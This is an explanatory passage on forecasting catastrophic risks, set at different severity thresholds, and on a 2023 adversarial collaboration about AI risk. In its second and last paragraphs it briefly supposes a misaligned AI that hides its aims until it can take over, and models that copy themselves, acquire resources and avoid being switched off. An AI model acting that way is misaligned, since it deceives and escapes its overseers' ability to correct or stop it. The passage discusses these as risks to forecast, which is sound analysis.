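Forecasters who are accurate about small events may not be accurate about the largest ones. Imagine two forecasters who both correctly expect one biological attack with at least fifty deaths every ten years. One thinks that 1 in 1,000 such attacks would kill a tenth of humanity, and the other thinks 1 in 100,000 would. If five small attacks happened over fifty years, both would have excellent records, but their forecasts for the higher threshold would still differ by a factor of a hundred. Risks also differ in how likely a small disaster is to become a very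 large one, which is why their rankings can reverse at a higher threshold.

The three sources differ in how much forecasters can learn from small events. Cyberattacks happen often enough to give forecasters regular feedback, at least on financial losses, but deadly biological attacks are rare. A misaligned AI that hid its aims until it could take over might cause no small disasters, so a good record on minor AI accidents would be weak evidence about takeover. At low thresholds, a ranking could easily compare a well-tested forecast for cyber misuse with an untested one for takeover.

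The 2023 adversarial collaboration summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found no early question that would settle the dispute between the sceptics and the concerned group. According to Karger, the best of its questions for 2030 would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 25-point gap between them.

The sceptics named one finding that would change their minds substantially. If an independent evaluator concluded by 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, the sceptics' estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 would rise from 0.1% to 1%. They gave such a finding only about a 1% chance, and their revised estimate would still be far below the concerned group's final 20%.
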